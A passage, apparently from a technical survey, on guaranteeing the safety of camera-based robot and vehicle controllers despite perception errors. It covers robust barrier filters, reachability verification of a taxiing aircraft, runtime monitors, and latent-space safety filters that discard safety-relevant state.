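The margin makes the controller more cautious even when the front end is right. With a perfect estimate, the robot in front of the wall stops at 1.6 metres instead of 2. If the camera errs by 0.4 metres in the other direction, the robot stops at 1.2. A more accurate front end lets the robot stop closer to the wall only if the designer can prove a smaller limit on its worst error, because the inequality doesn't depend on the average error.

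A large error can also leave the filter with no permitted action. Dean and colleagues show that an action exists as long as ε is smaller than the larger of these two numbers:

|G(x̂)| / L_G and (F(x̂) + αh(x̂)) / (L_F + L_h)

The first number depends on the controller's influence over h. Suppose one unit of action raises h at a rate of 0.5, and this rate changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. If the estimate is off by 0.5, the action could have no effect on h in the true state, and with a larger error it could lower h. A stronger action then uses up more margin than it gains. The second number covers states where the machine would remain safe without any action from the controller. If the error exceeds both numbers, every action fails the test.

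Designers often handle this by adding a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty in its optimisation. The filter then always returns an action, but it no longer guarantees safety. The formula also assumes that the motors can supply any action, so a real machine can run out of actions that meet the condition earlier than the formula predicts.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a margin that avoids the dead end. Their filter requires

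F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁|G(x̂)| + γ₂|G(x̂)|²

where the designer chooses the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂ without knowing the error. The margin vanishes where the action has no influence, so a permitted action always exists if the ordinary condition allows one and the motors have no limits. Small errors leave the safe set intact. Larger ones enlarge it by an amount that the designer can calculate once the error limit is known. With γ₁ = 0.4 and γ₂ = 0.1, the robot stays behind the 2-metre line for errors up to 0.4 metres, and an error of 0.6 takes it to 2.1 metres at most.

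The constants can still be too cautious for most of a journey. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts them while a tracked robot drives, using states sampled around the current estimate.

### Where the front end needs data

The same inequality can serve as a specification for the front end. Dean and colleagues rewrite the limit in terms of the true state, which halves it, because the estimate and the true state can each lie on the unfavourable side. The result is a map of the largest tolerable error at each state in the safe set. The front end needs to be accurate only where the action has little influence and the machine would not stay safe by itself.

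To turn this map into instructions for collecting data, they assume that the error at a state is at most

Lγ + σ / √N

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the state, σ reflects the noise in their labels, and L describes how quickly the relation between images and states changes. If M is the larger of the two numbers in the previous formula, evaluated at the true state, the designer needs

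N > 4σ² / (M − 2Lγ)²

With σ = 0.5 and Lγ = 0.02, a state with M = 0.24 needs more than 25 examples nearby, and a state with M = 0.14 needs more than 100. If M is no larger than 2Lγ, no number of examples within that distance is enough, so the designer has to count only closer examples.

This differs from the usual practice of minimising the average error over whatever data is available. However, the assumed error formula comes from a simple method that averages neighbouring examples, and even for that method it holds only with high probability at one fixed reading. Neural networks have no such formula. The Segway experiment did not test the rule either, because its 800 training images came from an even grid of positions and angles.

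### The smallest noise that causes a failure

A designer who wants to keep an existing neural controller and not add a filter needs to know how much sensor error the controller can tolerate. For the one-variable loop in the background section, algebra gave this tolerance as 5/7. For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, a tree search can compute the tolerance.

The search starts from one state. For each action on the list, it finds the smallest change to the reading that would make the network choose that action. The action the network would choose anyway needs no change to the reading. For the others, the search uses a verification tool called nnenum, which either proves that no reading within a given distance triggers the action or returns one that does. It narrows the answer to 0.01% of each variable's range by repeatedly halving the distance. A model of the plant then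 gives the next state for each action, and each of these states becomes a new branch.

The noise a path needs is the largest noise needed at any of its steps. The search always extends the path that has needed the least noise so far, and returns the first path to reach an unsafe state. No other unsafe path needs less noise. If one did, every step on it would need less noise than the worst step of the returned path, so the search would have explored all those steps first and returned that path instead.

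Its developers applied the search to four simulated systems: a cart balancing a pole, a lunar lander, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an aircraft joining a formation. They conclude that noise under 1% of each variable's range can make these systems fail. The collision-avoidance network failed with noise of 0.63%, but failure in the formation task required 7.1%, or a position error of just under 100 feet. In a comparison on the cart and pole, the least noise that caused failure was 1.6%.

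That comparison also shows how testing with attacks can overstate a controller's robustness. The best of three published attack methods first succeeded at 1.65%, close to the true minimum, but the other two needed 13.2% and 14.7%. Testing with only those two would have overestimated the controller's tolerance about eightfold.

If the front end's error always stays below the computed minimum, the system cannot reach an unsafe state from that starting point. Most of the failure paths the search found in the two aircraft tasks needed noise at more than three quarters of their steps, and no system failed from noise at one step alone.

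The budget holds for one starting state and an exact model of the plant. In the forward searches, it also holds only for a limited number of steps, which was 15 for the cart. The developers used an optimisation method to sample many starting states, but this gives no guarantee for the states they did not sample. The number of branches grows quickly with the number of actions. When the developers replayed their noise sequences on a version of the formation task with continuous controls, the aircraft came close but never collided.

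### Reporting the most dangerous plausible state

The tightened filter leaves the front end alone and changes the condition on the action. In their simulated cruise control, Miao and colleagues instead change the estimate before it reaches the controller. At each step, their module works out which states could have produced the front end's output. It picks the riskiest of those inside the invariant set and gives the controller the reading a perfect sensor would return in that state.

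Their theorem says that the car stays in its invariant set under three assumptions:

- The controller keeps the car in the set when perception is perfect.
- The set of possible states always contains the true one.
- Any action that keeps a riskier state in the set also keeps a less risky one there.

The controller's action is provably safe for the true state because it is safe for the riskiest candidate, and the true state is one of the candidates, so it is no riskier.

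For the robot in front of the wall, this method gives the same result as the tightened inequality. If the camera may be off by 0.4 metres, the riskiest candidate is x̂ + 0.4, so the standard filter allows u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4. The correction makes the robot safer but the front end less accurate by the usual measure, because it shifts even a perfect estimate by 0.4 metres.

In the car, a Bayesian neural network supplies the set of candidate states. Its weights are random variables, so repeated queries with the same input give different states. The researchers trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, collected in three hours of driving. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the camera alone. The correction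 kept those nine safe and made another 33 safe. With it, the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

The correction's benefit depended heavily on the steering controller. It recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. The candidate set contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, so the second assumption failed for the other 8.8%. The researchers tuned the risk function by trial and error to satisfy the third assumption, but did not prove that it does.

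### Planning around what the camera can see

Both remedies treat the error limit as given, but a controller can also reduce the error by steering to where the camera works well. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans the route and the response to errors together instead of relying on the separation principle.

Their front end passes each image through DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on general images, and compresses the result to a few numbers. Training pushes these numbers to be a linear function of the state, and pushes several successive readings to determine as much of the state as possible. They then measure the remaining error on calibration images and fit a polynomial that gives an error limit for each state.

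The controller follows a planned trajectory and corrects it in proportion to the differences between expected and actual readings. System Level Synthesis, the design method in the name, optimises directly how each disturbance spreads into later states and actions. For every constraint, such as the distance to an obstacle, the plan must satisfy

planned value + effect of all past disturbances + effect of all past perception errors ≤ limit

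The optimiser also tries to shrink the "tube", the reachable set around the plan, so it favours routes through areas that are seen clearly. In one test, a car had to cross a parking lot filmed from above, with a dark patch hiding the middle. The optimiser's route went around the patch, while a planner that assumed perfect sensing sent the car through it.

The table shows how often each controller violated a constraint in 750 simulated runs per task. One of the two comparison controllers plans as if sensing were perfect, and the other seeks out good views but leaves no safety margins.

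| Task | VISION-SLS | Assumes perfect sensing | No margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, sensor accurate in one area | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car, overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadcopter, onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid doing a backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The margins matter, but planning for better views helped only in the tasks where sensing quality differed strongly between places. For the humanoid, the error limit was the same everywhere, so planning for better views gave the same solution as assuming perfect sensing.

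Leeman and colleagues guarantee no constraint violations if the error limits hold, but the car violated a constraint in 12 runs. The most likely reason is the fitted polynomial, which may lie below some of the measured errors. In a test at 500 random states, the polynomial covered 91.4% of the errors with 50 calibration points and 99% with 500 or 1,500. The researchers note that conformal prediction could instead supply a limit with a statistical guarantee.

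In a simulated racing task with LiDAR, the method was safe in every run, while an earlier method based on conformal prediction was reported to be safe in 93%. A real wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, drove through an office three times using its own camera and stayed within the computed tube each time. Unlike a safety filter, the method replaces the existing controller, and its guarantee covers one planned manoeuvre. For the car in the parking lot, computing a 4.5-second manoeuvre took 3.6 seconds.

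## Aircraft taxiing: checking estimator and controller together

A designer can analyse the estimator, the controller and the vehicle as one system instead of adding a margin for the front end's error, as the tightened barrier condition does. Much of the research on this approach uses the same test problem, in which an aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway using a camera and a neural network.

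### The benchmark

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide. A flight simulator, X-Plane, supplies the view from a camera on the right wing. Software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a neural network estimates two numbers from it: the distance p from the centre line in metres, and the heading error θ in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

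steering angle = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

An aircraft that is 5 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees towards it. The aircraft must always stay less than 10 metres from the line.

To prove this, Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces a plausible image for any p and θ. They trained it on images of 10,000 states along a 200-metre stretch of runway. Two extra inputs represent differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator to the estimator gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for verification software.

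The researchers divided the possible states into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering angles for each cell, and worked out which cells could lead to which others. The aircraft stays on the runway from any position if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing away from the centre line, where it probably has too little time to turn.

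Like the Verisig proof for the racing car and its denoiser, this proof covers only the readings the sensor model can produce. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out that a learned generator may miss some real images. They instead calculate limits on every pixel's value from the geometry of the scene, by moving and rotating each object. They tested this on simple simulated scenes, such as a cart balancing a pole. A runway with skid marks and changing light is much harder to describe this way.

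### Reachability as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between two players. The controller chooses actions to keep the system safe, and an opponent chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, to make it fail. The value of a state is the smallest safety margin during the run if both players play optimally. For the aircraft, the margin is 10 − |p|. If the value is positive, the controller can keep the aircraft on the runway against any permitted disturbance. The states with a value of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force a failure.

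Software computes the values backwards from the end of the run. At each step, the value of a state is the smaller of two numbers:

- the safety margin in that state
- the value of the next state, if the controller picks the best action and the opponent then picks the worst disturbance

In continuous time this rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

The plant from the background section shows how this works. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1, and

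next x = 1.2x + u + d

where the action u is at most 0.25 in size and the disturbance d at most 0.1. When x is close to the upper limit, the best action subtracts 0.25 and the worst disturbance adds 0.1, so the next x is 1.2x − 0.15. The controller can guarantee one safe step from any x up to 0.958, and two safe steps from any x up to 0.924. As the horizon grows, this limit falls towards 0.75, where the next x is 0.75 again. Anything above 0.75 is still inside the permitted range but already lost.

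The usual software calculates the value at every point of a grid, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used this method to find out what risk the camera adds. The state consisted of the aircraft's position across and along the runway and its heading, and they obtained a simulator image for each of about a million grid points. They computed the unsafe states twice, once with the network's estimates and once with perfect ones.

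The network made additional states unsafe, mostly near the left and right edges of the runway. A check of the steering rule alone would count these states as safe. When the aircraft is near an edge and points away from the centre line, the camera captures little of the runway, and the network's estimates are poor. The result is approximate because the software uses only the images at the grid points.

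### RoVer-CoRe: one system with one opponent

In the game, the controller acts on the true state. With a front end it has only an estimate, so it cannot choose the best action for each state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025; conference version June 2026) presents RoVer-CoRe, which avoids this problem by fixing the controller in advance.

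RoVer-CoRe joins the observation function, which turns a state into a reading, to the state estimator and the controller:

state → reading → estimate → action → next state

The result is a single system with two outside inputs, the disturbance and the perception error. The opponent chooses both. In the background section, combining the plant and controller in the same way gave next x = 0.5x − 0.7e, where the error e is the only outside input.

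In their examples, Lin and colleagues simplify the first two links to x̂ = x + e, with a limit on each component of e. The images therefore affect the analysis only through the errors measured on them. They leave richer camera models, such as generators, to future work.

For the taxiing aircraft, the opponent's worst error is at one end of the permitted range, because the steering angle always falls as either estimate rises. For a neural controller, a verification tool computes the range of actions that the permitted errors could cause in each state, and the opponent may choose any action in that range. This can make the result too cautious but never too optimistic about the controller.

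### Results for the aircraft

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits that contain a chosen share of them. With limits containing 99.68% of the errors, an aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds, but with limits containing 99.7%, the opponent can drive it off the runway. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics card.

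The 99.68% is the share of errors on test images that fell within the limits, not the probability of a safe run. If the aircraft takes one image per second and the errors are independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the limits. Such an error may not cause a crash, but the proof does not cover it. However, errors in consecutive images are likely to be related, and Chakraborty and Bansal found that large errors cluster near the runway edges, where they do the most harm.

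The method also helps to tune the controller. Lin and colleagues varied the two steering gains and found combinations that remain safe at 99.7%. A very high gain on p makes the aircraft overcorrect when the network's position estimate is wrong. If the gain on θ is very high, the aircraft can drift off the runway while its estimated heading seems right.

The balance between the gains affects how far from the centre line the aircraft settles when an estimate has a constant error. With the original gains, an error of 1 metre in p̂ makes it settle 1 metre away, and an error of 1 degree in θ̂ makes it settle 0.59 metres away (0.44/0.74). Doubling only the gain on θ would double the second distance.

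### Results for the rover

The second example is a simulated lunar rover that drives around obstacles at 1 metre per second. It estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the limit on its estimation error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The researchers tested a planning controller and a neural network trained to imitate it.

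With perfect estimates, the neural controller reached the goal without a collision in the runs shown. With the lights off, RoVer-CoRe found starting states from which the worst permitted errors lead to a collision, and it identified those errors. The region it could not prove safe was larger for the neural controller than for the planner, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the verification tool overestimates the range of actions the network can take.

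Random testing missed many of the planner's unsafe states. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid point, and the results had settled after the first 1,000. Collisions often require a particular sequence of errors that random sampling is unlikely to produce.

Lin and colleagues also calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. A rule that switches on the lights just before this time runs out kept the rover safe in the runs that had previously ended in collisions. The rule switches them on slightly earlier for the neural controller.

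### Why step-by-step analysis loosens the result

Bounding each component separately can make a safe system look unsafe. Suppose x is between −1 and 1 in the one-variable loop, and the estimator is perfect. The action −0.7x is then between −0.7 and 0.7, and 1.2x is between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding these ranges puts the next x between −1.9 and 1.9, and the range grows to ±6.9 after three steps. If the software joins the components first, the next x is 0.5x, and the range shrinks to ±0.125 after three steps. The separate calculation gives a wider range because it includes impossible combinations, such as x = 1 with an action of +0.7, which the controller would choose only at x = −1.

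The calculation by Katz and colleagues has the same weakness. It combines the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, although the controller steers less to that side as the heading error grows. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) calls this one-step error. A second kind, multi-step error, builds up because after each step the software replaces the set of reachable states with the whole of every grid cell the set touches.

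Cai and colleagues reduce the one-step error by analysing the generator, estimator, controller and aircraft dynamics together. They reduce the multi-step error by chaining several copies of the loop into one large network, so the software rounds up to whole cells less often. Starting from a single cell, the earlier method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. The combined analysis found 40 when it treated the steps one at a time and 25 when it treated both at once.

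Over a longer run, the aircraft settles into a region near the centre line. For the same aircraft and controller, this region contained 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with the joined one-step analysis and 240 with the two-step analysis. The earlier method's region was 175% larger than the two-step region.

This difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. In one variant of the benchmark, the researchers doubled the height and width of the cells to save time. The earlier method and the one-step analysis then failed to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the two-step analysis succeeded. However, on the original benchmark, the two-step analysis took a total of 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 hours for the one-step analysis, according to an appendix to the preprint, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

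Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle, using a camera to estimate the distance. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. At 20 control steps per second, analysing one step at a time did not prove safety from any starting cell, even for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that can take it into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The analysis then treats every position in that cell as possible, so after about 100 steps the possible positions include a collision.

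Akinwande and colleagues settled the remaining cells in September 2026.

| Analysis | Proved safe | Shown unsafe by simulation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Two steps together | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Three steps together | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

Their procedure first looks for failures by simulation, then tries several kinds of proof on the remaining cells. Multi-step analysis settled only three cells, and the researchers do not yet know why. Backward analysis, which starts from a collision and finds which states could lead to it, settled 3,774. The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU hours.

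A slower controller can be easier to verify. When Cai and colleagues halved the control rate to 10 steps per second, the number of unsafe cells rose by 1.7%, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%. The car moves further in each step, so rounding up to whole cells matters less. The number of cells a method proves safe is therefore a poor measure of how safe a controller is.

RoVer-CoRe avoids much of this looseness because it works with one exact state at each grid point. At x = 1, with an estimation error of at most 0.1, the action is between −0.77 and −0.63, so the next x is between 0.43 and 0.57. Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a tool that tracks sets of states, on a simplified rover task with the same neural controller. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The computation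 needed for the grid limits RoVer-CoRe to systems with few state variables.

### GUARDIAN: checking each action during operation

The proofs above assume that the designer knows the possible errors before the aircraft moves. Rober, Rose and How (2026) instead calculate the uncertainty from each image as it arrives. Their system, GUARDIAN, is a safety filter between the controller and the aircraft, and it leaves the controller unchanged.

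Before operation, the software solves the ordinary game, in which the controller knows the state, and stores the value of every state. During operation it repeats four steps:

1. It takes the received image and considers every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. If the corruption is within this limit, the clean image is among them.
2. A neural-network verifier, CROWN, computes the lowest and highest estimate that the network could produce for any of these images. The software widens this range by the network's known maximum error on uncorrupted images, which gives a box of possible true states.
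3. It checks whether the controller's action would lead to a state with a value of at least zero from every state in the box, under every permitted disturbance. If so, the aircraft carries out the action.
4. Otherwise it chooses the action with the best worst-case value over the whole box.

For example, if the network's maximum error is 0.5 metres and the verifier gives estimates of p between 8.2 and 8.9 metres, the box runs from 7.7 to 9.4 metres.

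In the taxiing test, the corruption limit ε was 0.021 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Corruption within this limit, chosen to mislead the network, drove the aircraft off the runway without filtering, but the aircraft stayed on with GUARDIAN. Each step took an average of 0.032 seconds on an ordinary processor, within the control period of 0.1 seconds. For a short stretch, the box extended beyond the safe set, and GUARDIAN commanded the sharpest possible right turn. The researchers then simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the boxes, and all stayed on the runway.

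The safety theorem covers such moments under two assumptions. First, for each state near the edge of the safe set, one steering direction must help in all nearby states. Second, the box must be small enough that the same direction helps in all of its states that need correction. If the box includes states near both edges of the runway, for example, a right turn may keep the aircraft on the runway from one edge but take it off from the other. A designer can check the first assumption in advance, but the software has to check the second at every step. The theorem also applies only to systems with a single control input, or to systems that separate into parts with one input each.

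In another experiment, a simulated robot estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. A measurement error of up to 0.05 had a larger effect when the landmarks formed a triangle than when they formed a square. GUARDIAN's boxes grew where the readings were less informative, and it intervened more there. It kept the robot inside its permitted area in all the sample runs, while the standard filter, which treats the estimate as correct, did not.

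Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters, including one that uses the measurement-robust condition from the previous section. In a one-variable test, a measurement error of 0.1 could shift the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. The robust filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues used the same margin at both ends, while its adaptive version let the system cross the lower limit. The measurement-robust filter was safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN. When the measurement error doubled to 0.2, the measurement-robust filter sometimes had no permitted action, but GUARDIAN kept the system safe.

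The main restriction is the corruption limit of 0.021, about 2% of the range from black to white, which a shadow, sun glare or a single dead pixel can exceed. A larger ε widens the box, and eventually the second assumption fails. GUARDIAN also needs a maximum error for the network on uncorrupted images. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the rarest 0.3% of errors were large enough to make the proof fail, so a limit that covers every error might be too wide to use.

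### When the monitor reads the same corrupted data

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, built a safety system for the taxiing aircraft. They computed which states lead off the runway in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies, and trained a classifier on the corresponding images. When the classifier labels an image dangerous, a simple fallback controller takes over. Detectors based on large estimation errors did worse, because the same error can be harmless in the middle of the runway and dangerous at the edge.

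Conformal prediction limits the share of dangerous images that the classifier misses, if new images resemble the calibration images. The classifier uses the same camera as the estimator, so an unfamiliar corruption that makes the aircraft appear to be on the centre line may mislead both networks.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a monitor can still protect a system whose readings are partly false. The paper concerns mobile networks, but its main theorem applies to any linear system with several sensors. Suppose that up to q sensors may report anything, the others are exact, and the monitor intervenes only when the system has actually left a set of safe operating states. Such a monitor can guarantee safety only if the readings still determine the quantity that matters for safety no matter which 2q sensors are removed. Under the theorem's conditions,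 this is also sufficient.

The number is 2q because the monitor has no information about which sensors are wrong. The drone example therefore needed three sensors to tolerate one false reading, so that any two could be removed and the third would still give the position. If the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe state can produce the same readings, and neither more computing power nor a better detector can then tell them apart.

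A monitor can still preserve safety by accounting for every state that fits the readings, as GUARDIAN does with its box. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a monitor that relied on a single plausible state never intervened, and the system left its safe set. A monitor that considered all plausible states switched to the fallback in time. However, whoever controls the corrupted sensors can then trigger the fallback by moving the system close to the limit. If an aircraft's fallback is to stop, they could make it stop repeatedly.

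The taxiing aircraft has only one camera, so it fails the condition if the whole image can be arbitrarily wrong. GUARDIAN's guarantee is consistent with this because it assumes every pixel is nearly right. Under larger corruption, the aircraft would need other sources of information about its position.

Al-Eryani shows that the type of sensor added matters as well as the number. If sensors that cannot be corrupted determine the state by themselves, the monitor can tolerate errors in all the others at once. In the paper's example, this took three trusted sensors and raised the number of false sensors the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

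## When an encoder discards what the safety proof needs

A safety filter can have too little information even when every sensor works perfectly, because the front end may discard what the filter needs. This can happen whenever a network compresses the readings into a short description and the filter uses only that description. ARMOR's front end works this way, with an encoder that summarises a drone's situation in 20 numbers.

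### Safety filters on a learned description

Some dangers are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write as an equation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, studied a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. People can label the images in which sweets have spilled, but nobody has convenient equations for how sweets slide out of a bag. The researchers therefore built a latent safety filter, which learns from recorded runs and has four parts:

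- An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, z, called the latent state.
- A world model predicts the next z from the current z and the action.
- A classifier gives each z a score, which is negative if a failure has happened.
- A value function, like the one computed for the taxiing aircraft, estimates the worst score still to come.

When the value is about to become negative, the filter replaces the planned action with the safest one available. In tests, this cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. The researchers point out that the assurance holds only in the robot's "representation of the world".

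Two physical states that the encoder maps to the same z get the same score, value and action. An encoder that compresses its input has to merge some states, and its training may not favour keeping apart the states whose differences matter for safety. World models are usually trained to predict the next z. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), an encoder can meet this goal while discarding every part of the state that grows by itself.

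Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed the consequences on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated, with the threshold set at 72°C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, it never failed. They estimated that a colour image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, while a thermal image removes about 80%. Ordinary accuracy scores differed much less, at 87% for colour images and 97% for thermal ones.

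This measure shows that information is missing, but not how the missing quantity will change. This matters because a quantity that soon decays is much less dangerous than one that keeps growing.

### A safe run and an unsafe run with the same description

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, use a system with two state variables to show how bad the problem can be:

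rate of change of x₁ = u + c x₂

rate of change of x₂ = b x₁ − a x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. True safety depends on both:

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂

where ℓ is a positive constant, and the state is safe as long as h is not negative. In the critical case c is zero, so x₂ has no effect on x₁, and a is negative, so x₂ grows by itself.

Suppose the controller sets u = 0, with example values a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5. Two runs start at x₁ = 0 and differ only in the variable the encoder drops.

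| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ at the start | 0 | 0.1 |
| z and u throughout | 0 | 0 |
| True safety h at the start | 1 | 0.95 |
| h after 3 time units | 1 | about 0 |
| h after 6 time units | 1 | about −19 |

The model "rate of change of z = u" has zero error in both runs. The function 1 − z satisfies the condition for a control barrier function on this model, yet it stays at 1 while run B becomes increasingly unsafe.

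A monitor placed after the encoder receives only z and u. Even if it stores their whole history, it has the same data in both runs and must give the same verdict.

Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function φ of the description that never overstates true safety, meaning that φ(z) is at most h(x) for every reachable state x with description z. In run B, h decreases without bound while z stays at 0, so φ(0) would have to be lower than every number. No certificate can exist, so the designer has to change what the encoder keeps.

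### Three conditions, and what happens without them

The example combines three conditions:

- The description never reveals the dropped variable, even over time.
- The dropped variable is unstable, so it grows by itself.
- True safety falls without limit as the dropped variable grows.

If c is not zero, x₂ affects how z moves, and a monitor can calculate x₂ as (rate of change of z − u)/c. Kalman filters solve estimation problems like this one, but the problem becomes hard when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

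If a is positive, x₂ is stable and stays within a limited range as long as x₁ does. A certificate can then allow for the worst value in that range.

To remove the last condition, Mootz and colleagues replace ℓx₂ in the safety function with ℓ tanh(x₂). The function tanh levels off at 1, so the hidden variable can lower h by at most ℓ, however large it becomes. The certificate

φ(z) = 1 − z − ℓ

then never overstates safety. With ℓ = 0.5, keeping z at or below 0.5 guarantees that the state is safe, although x₂ is still hidden and still grows. The certificate simply assumes the worst at all times, which costs half a unit of room.

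An unlimited fall in safety alone rules out a certificate based on the current z. Because the system is unstable, it can reach such a fall even when it starts in a small region. A record of past z values doesn't help, because they contain no trace of the fall.

### How much safety carries over

Earlier work had already carried proofs from a compressed description back to the physical system, with a margin for model error. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, measure this error by γ, the largest gap between how the description really moves and how the model predicts it will move. Let L be the steepest slope of the barrier φ, and α the rate in the barrier condition. With model error, the condition weakens to

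rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ falls to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. The model error therefore weakens the safety guarantee by a margin of Lγ/α.

In one of their examples, a car must stay at least 4.5 units from another car. The description keeps the relative position of the cars and the first car's heading, which takes three numbers instead of six. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 pushes the cars together, and with L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5. The researchers therefore set the barrier at a distance of 5, and the simulated car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5.

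This description keeps everything that matters for safety, which depends only on the distance between the cars. In general, Lutkus and colleagues let the barrier certify a description only if no unsafe state shares it. In the example with x₁ and x₂, every description belongs to some unsafe state, so the barrier can't certify any of them. Their theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to this example.

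Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, use a similar idea to transfer a barrier from a simple model to a complex machine, subtracting a margin that grows with the mismatch between the two. In simulation, a barrier designed for a point that accelerates freely in any direction kept a quadcopter clear of obstacles that its planned path would have hit. Their construction makes the mismatch in the dynamics exactly zero in this example, so the result does not test how well the margin covers a real mismatch.

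Mootz and colleagues add the margin that the earlier conditions leave implicit. For each description they choose one reference state and measure how far true safety can drop below its value there among all reachable states with the same description. The largest such drop is D, which they call the fibre defect. If the barrier holds on the model and doesn't overstate the safety of the reference states, then

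true safety ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

For example, with L = 1, γ = 0.4 and α = 4, model error lowers the safety bound by 0.1. If D is 0.3, the true safety value can be as low as −0.4.

The bound limits how badly the system can fail, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a negative value means failure. To guarantee safety, the designer has to subtract the margin from the barrier that the filter enforces. In the example, the filter treats φ = 0.4 as the edge of the safe set instead of φ = 0. Model error can then push φ down to 0.3, and the hidden variation can take away another 0.3, which leaves the true safety value at zero or above.

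After the shift, the designer must check the barrier condition again at the new edge, where the available actions may not be strong enough to satisfy it. If φ never exceeds 0.4, the safe set is empty.

*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of uncertainty, measurement error. Its method passes a whole set of possible states through the encoder and checks the barrier for the worst one. In simulation, a quadcopter with a hanging load flew through a gate without collision in all five attempts, compared with one in five when the filter checked only the estimated state. A better sensor would shrink the set, but it would not separate states that the encoder merges. The measured model error, 2.46, was also too large for a formal guarantee on the physical system.

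### Detectability

Detectability determines whether D is finite. A system is detectable if every part of the state that the readings never reveal dies out by itself, so the effect of a wrong guess about it fades. A linear plant is detectable exactly when some filter gain makes the error of an estimator such as the Kalman filter decay.

Safety requires slightly less, because a hidden part may grow forever if safety does not depend on it. In the example with x₁ and x₂, if h were just 1 − x₁, the growth of x₂ would not affect safety.

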